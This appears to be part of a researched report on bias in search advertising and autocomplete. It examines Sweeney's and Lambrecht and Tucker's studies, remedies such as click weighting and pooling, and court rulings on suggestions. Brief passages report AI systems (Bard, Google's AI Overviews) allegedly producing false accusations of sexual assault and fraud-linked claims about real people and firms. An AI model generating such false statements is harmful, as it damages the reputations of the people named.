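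The gap could arise even if all of this is true. An advertiser can give Google several texts for the same search. Google treats them as equally good at first, then favours whichever gets more clicks. If people searching for someone named Tyrone click on "Arrested?" more often than people searching for someone named Jill, Google will show it more often beside Tyrone, even if nobody at either company thinks about race. Several texts did compete for the same names. Of the 228 names that brought up Instant Checkmate advertisements on both websites, only 42 got the same advertisement on each.

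Sweeney offered people's clicks as one possible explanation among several, but she had no data on clicks and could not test it. Another possibility was that Google keeps some advertisements in temporary storage and shows those more often. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which seems to be an older report that went online that year, goes further than Sweeney did and states that Google's system "presumably" inherited a racial bias from people's behaviour.

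An experiment on Meta's platform gives clear evidence that an advertising system can magnify its users' preferences. For *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024), Sehgal and Svirsky ran advertisements in Brazil and the United States with photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned models. An advertiser would have to spend $1,159 on the dark-skinned models to get the engagement that $1,000 bought with the light-skinned ones. When the photographs shared a budget, Meta's software spent roughly 64% of it on the light-skinned models. That was 78% more than it spent on the dark-skinned models, although engagement with them cost only 16% more. The experiment used photographs rather than names, and Google's software may work differently from Meta's.

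Such learning is harder with full names than with photographs, because few people search for a name like "Latisha Smith" and even fewer click on an advertisement beside it. Google could hardly have learned which text works best for that name unless it pooled clicks from many names, for example from everybody called Latisha, and it is unclear whether it did.

### The same advertisement 865 times

Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, studied the question by running their own advertisements. They combined Sweeney's 62 first names with 14 common surnames and left out three combinations that belonged to well-known people, such as the blues singer Tyrone Davis. They set up a separate Google advertising campaign for each of the other 865 names.

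Using the same surnames for both groups removes one possible cause of Sweeney's result. If Instant Checkmate did assign its ad texts by surname, some texts could have appeared more often beside Black people's names because some surnames are more common among Black Americans. Census figures in the paper show that 53% of Americans called Jackson are Black, compared with 11% of those called Miller.

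Every campaign showed the same advertisement for federal government jobs and offered Google up to $10 per click. The campaigns ran for six weeks in 2019.

| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 433 | 432 |
| Average impressions | 13 | 88 |
| Campaigns with no impressions | 108 | 16 |
| Average click-through rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a quality score | 74% | 95% |
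| Campaigns still eligible at the end | 22% | 11% |

Google's quality score for an advertisement depends partly on how many clicks Google expects it to get. If the score is too low, the advertisement stops being eligible and Google no longer shows it. Every campaign that received a score got a low one, for Black and white names alike, and more than half got the lowest possible. But by the end of the six weeks, the advertisement was twice as likely to be eligible beside a Black name as beside a white one.

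Lambrecht and Tucker argue that Google had less chance to learn about the Black names because people search for them less often. The white first names in the experiment were about four times as common in the US population as the Black ones.

### How rare names keep a bad advertisement

Suppose that Google has to show an advertisement to 100 people before it can tell that it is a failure. Lambrecht and Tucker imagine two groups, one of 300 Black people and one of 3,000 white people. Google learns about each group separately, so 100 people in each see the advertisement before it disappears:

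100 / 300 = 33% of the Black group

100 / 3,000 = 3% of the white group

The same number of Black and white people see the advertisement, but a Black person is ten times as likely to see it as a white person. Lambrecht and Tucker follow legal scholars who consider it fairer to compare these likelihoods than the numbers of people.

An audit's result can also depend on how far the process has gone. If the advertisement disappears after 100 searches for a name, it disappears after one week from a common name searched 100 times a week, and after ten weeks from a rare name searched ten times a week. An auditor would find it only beside the rare name in the fifth week, and would find no difference between the names in the twelfth.

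This can distinguish slow learning from prejudiced clicks, because a gap caused by prejudiced clicks should grow and then persist. Neither study reports results week by week. Sweeney saved further results from 30 websites, but her paper doesn't analyse them. Even if the gap closed, the problem would recur, because companies keep launching new advertisements and each one restarts the process.

The theoretical paper *Signed Exposure* (2026) makes a related argument about algorithms that learn from engagement. Such an algorithm directs attention to some people because it is uncertain about them, so the learning itself burdens them when attention can do harm.

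Slow learning can also work in a rare group's favour. In a second experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised help with employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" and the name of a religious group. After one day, Google had given the advertisement a low score for "jewish" and "muslim", where it had appeared 18 and 20 times, so the people who searched for help most often no longer saw it. For most other religions, it had appeared at most twice and was still eligible to be shown.

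The advertisement stayed eligible for "christian" after 25 impressions and two clicks, compared with one click for "jewish" and none for "muslim". With numbers this small, a single click may have determined the outcome. An advertisement with a click rate of one in 200 has a 90% chance of getting no clicks in 20 impressions, so a decision about eligibility made that early can't depend much on clicks.

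### Controlling for search volume

Lambrecht and Tucker used regressions to check whether rarity explains the gap in eligibility between Black and white names. A coefficient of 0.111 means campaigns for Black names were 11.1 percentage points more likely to be eligible.

| What the regression controls for | Coefficient for Black names | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.111 | 0.025 |
| Impressions | 0.103 | 0.025 |
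| Impressions and search volume | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| The same, and whether Google had reported a quality score | 0.038 | 0.028 |

Controlling for search volume removes more than half of the gap, and the rest is no longer statistically significant. This control doesn't over-adjust, because it counts searches for the name alone, not searches about arrests. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −1 to 10 percentage points, so it could be anything from zero to nearly the original gap.

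Campaigns for Black and white names with similar search volumes did not differ significantly in eligibility. Among 449 campaigns for names with about 550 searches a month, those for Black names were 3 percentage points more likely to be eligible than those for white names. Among 199 campaigns for names with about 5,500 searches, they were 6 points less likely. These volumes are the midpoints of Keyword Planner's wide bands. If the white names were nearer the top of each band, some of the effect of rarity would still look like an effect of race.

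The results are also weaker evidence about the learning itself than they might seem. Google had scored nearly every campaign that had appeared even once, so the difference between 74% and 95% with a quality score mostly reflects how many campaigns never appeared. Of the 96 eligible campaigns for Black names, 35 had no impressions, compared with one of the 48 for white names. Lambrecht and Tucker keep the campaigns with no impressions in the main analysis because anyone who searched for those names could have seen the advertisement. Without them, the gap falls from 11 points to 7.5, and search volume still accounts for more than half of it.

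Prices also had some effect. Google's estimate of the bid needed to reach the first page of results averaged $12.15 for white names and $11.21 for Black names. Adding that estimate to the regression with impressions lowers the coefficient from 0.103 to 0.065, a larger drop than the "limited extent" that Lambrecht and Tucker describe. But if Google's estimate depends on the quality score, controlling for the estimate removes some of the effect of learning.

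An eligible advertisement also did not always appear on the screen. A rough calculation suggests that, over the full six weeks, the advertisement may have appeared beside a larger share of searches for white names. The white names averaged about 13,000 searches a month and the Black names about 4,600, or roughly 18,200 and 6,500 in six weeks. Dividing the average impressions by the six-week figures gives 0.5% for white names and 0.2% for Black names. A few very popular names dominate those averages, so this is weak evidence, but the experiment did not show that people who looked up Black names saw the advertisement more often.

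### About 60 clicks and 270

Lambrecht and Tucker reject prejudiced clicks as the cause because the two groups' average click-through rates, 0.53% and 0.56%, are almost the same. Those averages give every campaign equal weight, however many people saw it. The median campaign had no clicks. The highest rate was 50%, presumably from one click in two impressions, and that campaign would account for about a quarter of its group's average.

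Averages based on so few clicks are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 percentage points lower for Black names to 0.3 points higher. The true rate for Black names could therefore be anywhere from about a third of the rate for white names to 1.6 times that rate.

Adding up all the clicks and all the impressions gives a different result. A footnote in the paper puts these pooled rates at 1.1% for Black names and 0.7% for white names, which makes it possible to estimate the number of clicks:

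| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 433 × 13 ≈ 5,600 | 432 × 88 ≈ 38,000 |
| Pooled click-through rate | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Clicks | about 60 | about 270 |

If every impression were independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.001), and people would appear to click about one and a half times as often beside Black names as beside white names. Lambrecht and Tucker say they did not find such a difference.

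But impressions for the same name are not independent. One person may search for a name several times, and some names may attract searches from people looking for work. If a single Black name had 300 impressions and supplied 20 of the 60 clicks, the rate for all the other Black names would be about 0.8%, close to the white rate. If such clustering doubled the standard error, the p-value would rise to about 0.1.

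The click counts make it unlikely that people clicked the ads three times as often beside Black names as beside white names. It's still possible that they clicked 50% more often, and a system that learns from clicks could turn that difference into a large gap over time. Lambrecht and Tucker could make the estimate more precise by publishing the clicks and impressions for each name.

Sweeney hypothesized that people are more likely to click on "Arrested?" beside a Black name because of a stereotype about crime. An advertisement for government jobs does not evoke that stereotype, so even perfectly equal click rates would not have answered her question.

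### Can slow learning explain the arrest advertisements?

Slow learning could help to explain why Instant Checkmate's advertisements of all kinds appeared so much more often beside Black-identified names on Google in 2012, but it explains their wording less well. Until Google has learned something about a name, it should show each of the company's texts about equally often, including those that mention arrest. For arrest texts to be less common beside white-identified names, Google would have had to learn from searches for those names that neutral texts do better.

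So slow learning explains the wording only if people generally prefer the neutral texts and Google had not yet learned this for the Black names. That is possible, but it is almost the opposite of the idea that people are especially likely to click on "Arrested?". The companies' click records from 2012 would show which explanation is right.

Lambrecht and Tucker accept that other causes, including deliberate choices by advertisers, may have contributed to Sweeney's result. In their own 2019 data, companies selling public records were still more visible beside Black names. On average, each company's advertisements got 18.3% of the available impressions for Black names and 10.3% for white names. They do not report the text of those advertisements.

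Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either study by early December 2026. A useful replication would show an arrest text and a neutral text beside Black and white names that are searched equally often, and record the clicks every week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 0.7% and 1.1%, it would need about 8,700 impressions for each combination of group and text, even if impressions were independent. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, Black names produced about 5,600 impressions in six weeks. The experiment would also cause the harm it studies, because it would put the word "arrested" beside the names of real people.

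### From advertisements to suggestions

Slow learning affects suggestions differently from advertisements. Google shows a new advertisement until it proves unpopular, but a completion usually has to become popular before Google shows it. A rare name may therefore have a bad advertisement beside it for weeks and no search suggestions at all. An audit of suggestions for rare names is more likely to find empty lists than the extra bad suggestions that Lambrecht and Tucker's result would suggest.

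The exception is a completion that the search engine borrows from similar names or generates with a language model. Like a new advertisement, it can appear before anyone has asked for it. Suppose an engine guesses "husband" for every newly elected woman and drops the guess if too few of the first 100 people who see it are interested. The engine would drop a bad guess within a day for Anna Keller, whose name gets 9,000 searches a month, but would take ten months for a village councillor whose name gets ten searches a month.

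If one group's names are rarer, its members would get bad guesses for longer, even if the engine guessed equally badly for everybody. An auditor could check whether Google makes such guesses by recording the suggestions for newly elected councillors every week from election night. If nearly all of them get the same few completions at first, and these disappear sooner for councillors who are searched for more often, slow learning is probably the reason.

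## Correcting a difference, and what the law requires

A village councillor whose name gets ten searches a month attracts too few clicks for a search engine to learn much from them, however carefully it counts. A better way of counting would do little for the councillor, though it might help Anna Keller. Each cause of a difference between names needs its own remedy, and most remedies have a cost:

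| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different jobs or news coverage | None in the engine | The gap stays |
| Position bias | Weight clicks by the chance that users noticed the suggestion | Unreliable estimates for rare names |
| Slow learning | Pool evidence across names | Other people's searches affect a person's list |
| Prejudiced searches | Exclude sensitive topics after every name, or take completions from web text | Some useful suggestions disappear |
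| Stereotypes in a language model | Show a completion only if enough people have searched for it with that name | Shorter lists for little-known people |
| Paid manipulation | Discount sudden bursts of identical searches | Real news reaches the list later |
| An uneven filter | Apply one rule to every name | More removals, or more insults |

### Weighting clicks

If a click requires a user both to notice a suggestion and to want it, an engine can estimate how many people want it by dividing:

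estimated demand = click rate ÷ probability that users notice the suggestion

Suppose that Keller's list has "husband" in first place and "tax plan" in fifth, and that the engine has shown both 1,000 times:

| Completion | Clicks | Click rate | Users who notice it | Estimated demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husband (first) | 60 | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| tax plan (fifth) | 30 | 3% | 20% | 15% |

"Husband" gets twice as many clicks, but more people want "tax plan", so the engine should move it up.

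The answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. If 30% of users notice the fifth place, the two completions are equally popular, and if 40% do, "husband" rightly ranks higher. An engine can measure these percentages by shuffling the list for some users, but those users get worse suggestions.

Demand is harder to estimate for rare names. If a name is shown 20 times in fifth place, one click would put estimated demand at 25%, and no clicks would put it at zero. Demsyn-Jones (2024), in *Position bias in features*, tested this kind of weighting in controlled experiments. It produced nearly the best possible ranking in ideal conditions, but its estimates varied more as position bias grew. In several scenarios it did worse than uncorrected click rates, and Demsyn-Jones suggests giving the ranking system both the corrected and uncorrected rates.

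Block, Kidambi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea indirectly to suggestions in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*. They weighted clicks on search results, then rated each suggestion by how high it would place the result the user wanted. Suppose someone searches for "anna keller" and clicks the fifth link, a page about her tax plan. If the chance of noticing a link is proportional to one divided by its position, a suggestion that would put the same page first scores 1 ÷ (1/5) = 5.

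Block and colleagues tested this on Amazon product titles with simulated clicks. The top suggestion scored 1.297 on average with the weights and 1.200 without them, where 1 is the score of the user's original query. A perfect choice would have scored 2.587. They also proved that the variance of these estimates has no upper limit unless engineers cap the weights, which reintroduces some of the bias.

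For people's names, an advantage of this method is that a suggestion such as "scandal" gets credit only when people open the pages it leads to, not merely when they click on it. But they may well open scandalous pages too.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) adds another factor to the formula, the chance that a search gets any clicks. People usually click on one or two results even if ten are relevant, so an engine that treats every unclicked result as unwanted will underrate good ones. The same could happen to search suggestions when several completions are useful.

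None of these methods removes prejudice from the clicks. If a stereotype leads 15% of the people who look up a Black man to want to know whether he has been arrested, a perfect correction will produce a figure of 15%. If "arrested" was in fifth place, the correction may even move it up.

### Pooling evidence across names

Slow learning calls for more data, and an engine can borrow it from other names. A simple way is to mix each name's own click rate with the average for all names:

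estimate = (clicks for this name + *m* × average rate) / (showings for this name + *m*)

The number *m* sets how much weight the average gets. Take the engine that guesses "husband" for every newly elected woman, and suppose 1% of people who see the guess choose it. A village councillor's list has had ten showings and one click, a rate of 10%. With *m* at 100, the estimate is (1 + 1)/(10 + 100) = 1.8%, so the engine can drop the bad guess without waiting ten months. For Keller, with 450 clicks in 9,000 showings, the estimate is 4.96%, close to her own rate of 5%.

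Lambrecht and Tucker recommend that platforms consider pooling, which might save time, but they did not test it. Their 865 campaigns for the same advertisement had about 44,000 impressions in six weeks, or roughly 1,000 a day. In their experiment on religion, Google gave the advertisement a low score after about 20 impressions. If Google had treated the 865 campaigns as one, it might have reached 20 impressions within the first hour.

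The drawback is that real differences take longer to appear. If a councillor's husband has applied to build on the village green, people have a good reason to search for him, but the average for other women will hide their interest at first.

It also matters which names the engine pools. If it pools everyone called Lakisha, a stereotype that affects searches for one Lakisha will spread to others whom nobody has looked up. Pooling people who hold the same office seems safer.

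### Excluding topics after any name

If users' searches are prejudiced, a search engine can stop suggesting topics such as crime, health, religion and sex after people's names. Google already restricts many completions of this kind. The restriction should cover every name, because protecting only Black people would require the engine to guess who is Black.

A filter that applies the same rule to every name can still work less well for some groups, because the engine first has to detect that the typed text is a person's name. This is probably easier for "Emily Baker" than for a name that is rare in its data. An auditor should therefore check how often the filter misses names in each group.

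Published results for filters can be hard to interpret. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) describes a filter built into a model that writes completions. People checked 3,000 samples of what users saw. The share of pornographic suggestions fell by 0.21 percentage points, and the share of misinformation fell by 0.04 points, or about one suggestion in 3,000. The original rates are confidential, so the filter may have removed most of the harmful suggestions or only a small part of them.

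### Using web text instead of searches

Another option is to take completions from the clickable text of links, as *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* proposes. For the comparison with the AOL log, the paper used about half a billion English web pages and kept only text that appeared at least 15 times, which left 46 million possible suggestions. The scores depended on how much the user had typed (1 would be perfect):

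| Typed so far | Query log | Link text |
|---|---|---|
| First character | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| First word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| First two words | 0.354 | 0.415 |
| First three words | 0.365 | 0.440 |

Link text did better on queries of at least two words, and most people's names are that long. But the test counted a two-word query as correct even if the system only returned the two words already typed. Link text may have done better partly because it supplied 46 million possible suggestions, while AOL's query log supplied 3.3 million. Google's log is far bigger than AOL's, so Google might lose accuracy by switching to link text.

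The paper did not measure whether link text contains less misinformation, and it did not test names separately. It acknowledges that people can manipulate links too, and that links may be slower than searches to reflect news.

For names, basing suggestions on web text instead of searches would replace searchers' interests with those of journalists and bloggers. Pradel found that Wikipedia articles about right-wing women in the German parliament were more personal than those about right-wing men, while Google's suggestions showed the opposite. The switch could therefore create a gap that searches had not produced. It would also do little about a rumour that newspapers had repeated in headlines, as in the Wulff affair.

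### Testing again after a change

A smaller gap after a correction doesn't prove that the correction worked, because suggestions change anyway. Google could give the new system to a random half of its users and keep the old one for the rest. Suppose that women had 12 percentage points more family suggestions than men before the change:

| | Gap before | Gap after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 12 points | 10 points |
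| New system | 12 points | 6 points |

The gap fell by 6 points under the new system, but it would have fallen by 2 without any correction, so the correction accounts for 4.

The two halves should also have separate logs. Otherwise, searches from people who still see the old suggestions will influence the new list, and the test will underestimate the correction's effect. The test must also run long enough for clicks on the old suggestions to drop out of the training data.

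Rajan and colleagues ran a test of this kind at Walmart. Half of the shoppers got suggestions from the new neural network and half from the older system, and both systems drew on the same candidate queries. The score for how high the chosen suggestion ranked rose by 0.79% to 1.49%, depending on the device, while sales and clicks per search did not change measurably. Such a test is a sensible way to check whether a correction makes searching worse. But the new system differed from the old one in its design as well as its training data, so the test doesn't show how much the correction for position bias contributed.

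For names, the auditor should repeat the original measurements and add names that the engineers didn't use when designing the correction. A rank-weighted score, such as the one Haak and Schaer used, would show whether "husband" had moved from first place to ninth.

Outsiders can't assign users at random, but they can compare the change with a topic that the correction should not have affected, or with another search engine. Other causes are harder to rule out this way than with random assignment.

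### "Scientology" and "fraud"

Whether a company must make any of these changes depends on the country and the kind of harm. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), ruled on search suggestions in *Google “Autocomplete”* on 14 May 2013. The case concerned a businessman, identified as R.S., whose company sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he found that Google completed his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that he had not committed fraud, and that no search result linked him to either.

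Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google. The appeal court reasoned that the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Because this was true, the court said, R.S. had to put up with the suggestions.

The BGH disagreed. Google designs its suggestions to be useful, and they often are, so users expect a real connection between a name and the words after it, or at least think one possible. The judges therefore read the suggestions as stating that R.S. was connected to Scientology and fraud. They also treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's program had processed users' queries and produced the combinations.

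They then weighed R.S.'s reputation against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. At that stage of the case they had to assume the suggestions were false, and nobody has to accept false statements of fact about themselves.

But the BGH did not make Google liable for every false suggestion. Developing the software was a lawful business activity, and Google could be at fault only for failing to take reasonable precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, although filters might be necessary for a few subjects, such as child pornography. A search engine's operator therefore normally has to act only once it knows of a violation. If the person affected points out an unlawful suggestion, the operator must also prevent such violations in future.

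The BGH sent the case back to Cologne. In April 2014 the appeal court ruled for R.S. on "Scientology", which Google had at first refused to remove, but against him on "fraud", which Google had removed promptly. He received no compensation.

Some lawyers see a contradiction in the BGH's ruling, which treats suggestions as Google's own content but makes Google responsible for them only after a complaint, as if it were hosting someone else's blog. The compromise is practical, though, since no company could check whether every combination of a name and a word is true.

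### One person's reputation and a group's treatment

R.S. didn't have to show that Google treated him worse than anyone else. A claim about reputation or personality rights depends on what a suggestion implies about one person and whether that person has to accept it, so it can succeed even if the engine applies the same rule to every name.

Keller, by contrast, would probably lose a case like R.S.'s, because she has a husband and the suggestion is true and harmless. If "husband" appears much more often for women than for equally well-known men, that may be discrimination, but only a comparison of many names can show it. The dispute over "juif" ended without a ruling on that kind of claim.

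EU equality law allows group comparisons. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. National courts may accept statistics as evidence. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove there was none.

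An audit could supply the statistics, but the directive may not cover suggestions. It applies to areas such as employment, education and services available to the public, and the person using Google's service is whoever types the name, rather than the person harmed by the suggestions. The EU's directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services also excludes media content, and Google could argue that this exception includes suggestions. EU law against religious discrimination is mostly limited to employment.

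Complaints can reduce harm to individuals while increasing the difference between groups. Suppose "arrested" appears after 100 white-sounding names and 100 Black-sounding names, and 30 people in the first group can afford a lawyer but only 10 in the second. If Google removes the suggestion for everyone whose lawyer complains, 70 white-sounding names and 90 Black-sounding names will still have it. Companies could prevent this by checking whether the same word causes the same problem for other names.

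### Immunity when users supply the words

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act says that courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover content that the service helped to create or develop.

Google can argue that a suggestion such as "anna keller divorce" comes from its users, who typed those words. The argument is weaker if the engine took the ending from searches for another person's name or a language model generated it, because perhaps nobody ever typed the whole query. Whether the immunity applies could therefore depend on how the engine produces a suggestion.

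The closest recent American case is about a chatbot. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to continue suing Google over Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, according to Claims Journal (2026). Starbuck says Bard produced false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable.

Even without the immunity, a group that objected to suggestions would need a law to sue under. American civil rights laws mostly cover particular areas, such as hiring, housing and lending. An employer who rejected an applicant after seeing "arrested" beside a Black-sounding name may have broken the law, but that doesn't mean the search engine did.

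European courts have been less willing to treat suggestions as someone else's words. In OGH (2016), Austria's Supreme Court ruled that suggestions are the search engine's own content, so the usual protection for companies that host or link to other people's information does not apply.

Munich's regional court applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May. Two publishing companies had complained that an overview linked them with scams and subscription traps. Google had confused them with other firms. The court held Google directly liable for the false statements and denied it the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives intermediaries. UTS (2026) reported in July that Google said it would appeal.

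Autocomplete had a small part in the Munich case. The publishers said, and Google did not dispute, that when someone typed the company's name, Google suggested the query that produced the false answer. The court didn't have to decide whether the suggestion was lawful. But its reasoning may matter for Google's new AI-powered suggestions, which, like the overviews, are generated by a model. If courts extended that reasoning to suggestions, a person might no longer have to complain before Google became liable. However, accusations in an overview appear in full sentences, while a suggestion usually adds a word or two.

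The Munich case also shows that notifying a company can take some effort. The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The lawyers then used Google's online form. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

### Data protection and yearly risk assessments

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives individuals another way to object. Since 2014 people have been able to ask search engines to remove certain links from the results for their names, and courts weigh these requests against the public's interest in the information. German courts have ruled that the right to have data erased includes a right to stop a company from processing it again. A completion that follows someone's name is also information about that person, so there is a good argument that the same right covers suggestions.

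The GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, which are among the topics a search engine might exclude from suggestions for people's names. It protects only natural persons, so the Munich publishers couldn't use it. Like a claim about reputation, it works one person at a time.

Claimants don't always win. LG München I (2023) dismissed a request to remove search results because the claimant had asserted that the articles were false but hadn't provided enough proof. Frankfurt's appeal court refused an injunction against Google's Autocomplete (*OLG Frankfurt*, 2023). But in 2026, according to *Cyber Libel Updates*, Quebec's Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay 1.5 million Canadian dollars in punitive damages for refusing for years to remove a search result that linked to false and horrific allegations.

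The Digital Services Act may be more useful for differences between groups. It requires very large search engines to assess their systemic risks, including discrimination, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The redesigned search box could be such a feature. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and independent auditors check their compliance. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

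Nobody has to prove that a particular suggestion harmed a particular person. But the Act doesn't set a maximum gap between women's and men's suggestions or specify whether to adjust for search volume, so a company could in good faith choose a measure that shows no problem. The assessment would be more useful if it also reported the number of removals for each group.

### Does removal hide what the public should know?

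If a court convicts Stefan Roth of taking bribes, voters have good reason to know, and "bribery" is a useful suggestion. A rule that excludes crime-related suggestions for every name would remove it. The duty to act on complaints creates a similar danger, because Google loses almost nothing by deleting a suggestion but could be sued for keeping it. Roth's lawyer might get "bribery" removed simply by asking. The BGH's ruling offers limited guidance because the judges assumed that the accusations against R.S. were false, so they did not have to decide what happens when an accusation is true or still under police investigation.

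The usual reply is that removing a suggestion doesn't remove any information. The newspaper articles about Roth stay online, and anyone can type "stefan roth bribery" in full. A little evidence suggests that most people who want to ask a question do so without a suggestion. Google removed the suggestion "are jews evil" in 2016, and *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* cites a finding that people asked such questions about 10% less often in the year after than in the year before. If the removal caused the whole drop, about 90% of the searches continued without the suggestion. But the comparison had no control group, and news events could have raised or lowered interest.

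But this reply works only for people who already know what to ask. A voter who has never heard about the bribes will not search for them, and may miss them if the first page of results is full of Roth's own press releases. For a private person, that loss is usually small compared with the harm of showing an accusation to every employer who types the name. It can be serious for someone in public office, so an engine should allow well-documented accusations about how the person does the job. It should also publish how many of these exceptions it makes for women and men, and for different ethnic groups, because showing true accusations against one group and hiding them for another would create the same kind of difference it was trying to correct.
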